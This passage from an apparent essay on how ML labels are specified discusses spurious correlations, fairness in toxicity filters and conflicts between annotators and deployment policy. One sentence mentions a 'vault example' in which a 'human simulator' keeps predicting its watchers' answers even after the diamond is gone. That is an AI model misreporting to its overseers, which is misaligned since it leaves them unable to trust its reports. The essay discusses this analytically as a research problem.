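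A drawback of the message was that people who attend only to the laptop reveal nothing about how much its distance matters compared with keeping the cup upright. In simulations with one open feature, performance rose over the first few questions and then declined. One participant was unsure how much weight to give the named feature, and another preferred to balance the features without help.

In these studies, the designer, the labeler and the user are nearly the same person, which removes most conflicts about whose intention counts. But someone sitting near the robot might still want it to stay farther away than its user chose.

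### Reliable cues that people still reject

In many projects, nobody has said where the system will be used. In their review of research on spurious correlations, Bell and Wang found that papers that reject a correlation because it would not hold on new data rarely specify which new situations count. No correlation holds in every possible situation, so if correlations had to generalize without limits, all of them would be spurious. Even a "natural" change in a set of photographs could mean moving to another city or to another continent, and a cue might still predict the label after one move but not the other.

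The other objections in Bell and Wang's review, such as irrelevance and harm, can apply even to a cue that keeps working. They discuss a program that looked for pneumonia in chest X-rays from three hospitals. It had learned to use a metal token that technicians put on patients, because both the token's position and the frequency of pneumonia differed between hospitals. If only those three hospitals used the program and their habits never changed, the token would remain informative. A patient could still object that the token shows where the X-ray was taken, not the condition of their lungs.

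A defender of the deployment view could reply that this patient's complaint is about prediction. A program that uses the token will make mistakes about patients who are unusual for their hospital, and a program that examines lungs could avoid them. This reply is good when a better feature is available, but it doesn't show that the token should be ignored when the picture of the lungs is unclear. Doctors do consider how common a disease is among their patients.

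The reply is weaker when the objection is about fairness. Minority groups receive a great deal of online abuse, so a comment that mentions such a group is more likely than others to be toxic. Bell and Wang describe this correlation as true and stable. A program that uses it can gain accuracy overall while removing more harmless comments by or about those groups. Bell and Wang cite evidence that such programs have rated neutral words like "gay" and "lesbian" as highly toxic. Developers could count those errors more heavily, but they would have to decide how many missed insults to accept to avoid one wrongly deleted comment, and they can't work that out from data about the deployment.

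In other cases there may be no wrong answer to count. Most nurses are women, and most chief executives of large US companies are men. An image generator that depicts them that way reproduces facts that will probably hold for some time, but people can still object that it reinforces a stereotype. Bell and Wang say the developer has to choose between showing the world as it is and showing it as it could be.

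The view that prediction is enough also assumes that the right answers will be available in deployment. This was true of the search programs, because Tanaka and colleagues could rerun them on the stretched landscapes and see which did better. New film reviews do not come with labels, so someone has to decide whether to record the wording or the opinion. In the vault example, if the same people watch the same camera after the system goes into use, the human simulator will keep predicting their answers perfectly even when the diamond is gone.

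### When annotators and deployment disagree

In content moderation, annotators' labels can conflict with what the deployment requires. Suppose a social network asks 20 people whether they personally feel that a post insulting a football club's fans is hateful, and 12 say yes. The company wants a filter that enforces its policy, which bans attacks on religious and ethnic groups but not on football fans. The filter should therefore leave the post alone, even though the majority label is "hateful".

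The annotators answered the question they received, so none of them made a mistake. Röttger and colleagues would say that the company collected descriptive labels for a prescriptive purpose. The company could relabel the posts using its policy, although even long guidelines don't cover every case. If the company wanted to know how users will react, the same 20 answers would be useful, and the 12-to-8 split would be more informative than a single label.

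Coyne's distinctions explain when the company may overrule the annotators. If it hired them to apply its policy, it can correct the label. If it asked them for evidence of what the community finds hateful, it can keep its policy but shouldn't claim that the post is inoffensive. Twenty people who happened to accept a labeling job would not have the authority to set the rules, but if the company had promised that authority to a representative panel, it would have a reason to remove the post even though its own staff disagreed.

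Overruling annotators can also protect the people whose posts they judge. Röttger and colleagues cite research finding that non-Black annotators are more likely to rate African American English as toxic. If most annotators are non-Black, features of the dialect will help predict the majority label, and a filter trained on those labels may remove ordinary conversation between people who use it. Writers of the dialect could be outvoted even on a representative panel, and Coyne notes that developers may need to give some groups' answers extra weight.

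Coyne recommends dividing such a task into separate questions and choosing annotators to suit each one. People who know the dialect could label whether a post attacks anyone, the company's policy staff could label whether its rules ban that kind of attack, and a representative panel could decide whether the rules should ban it.
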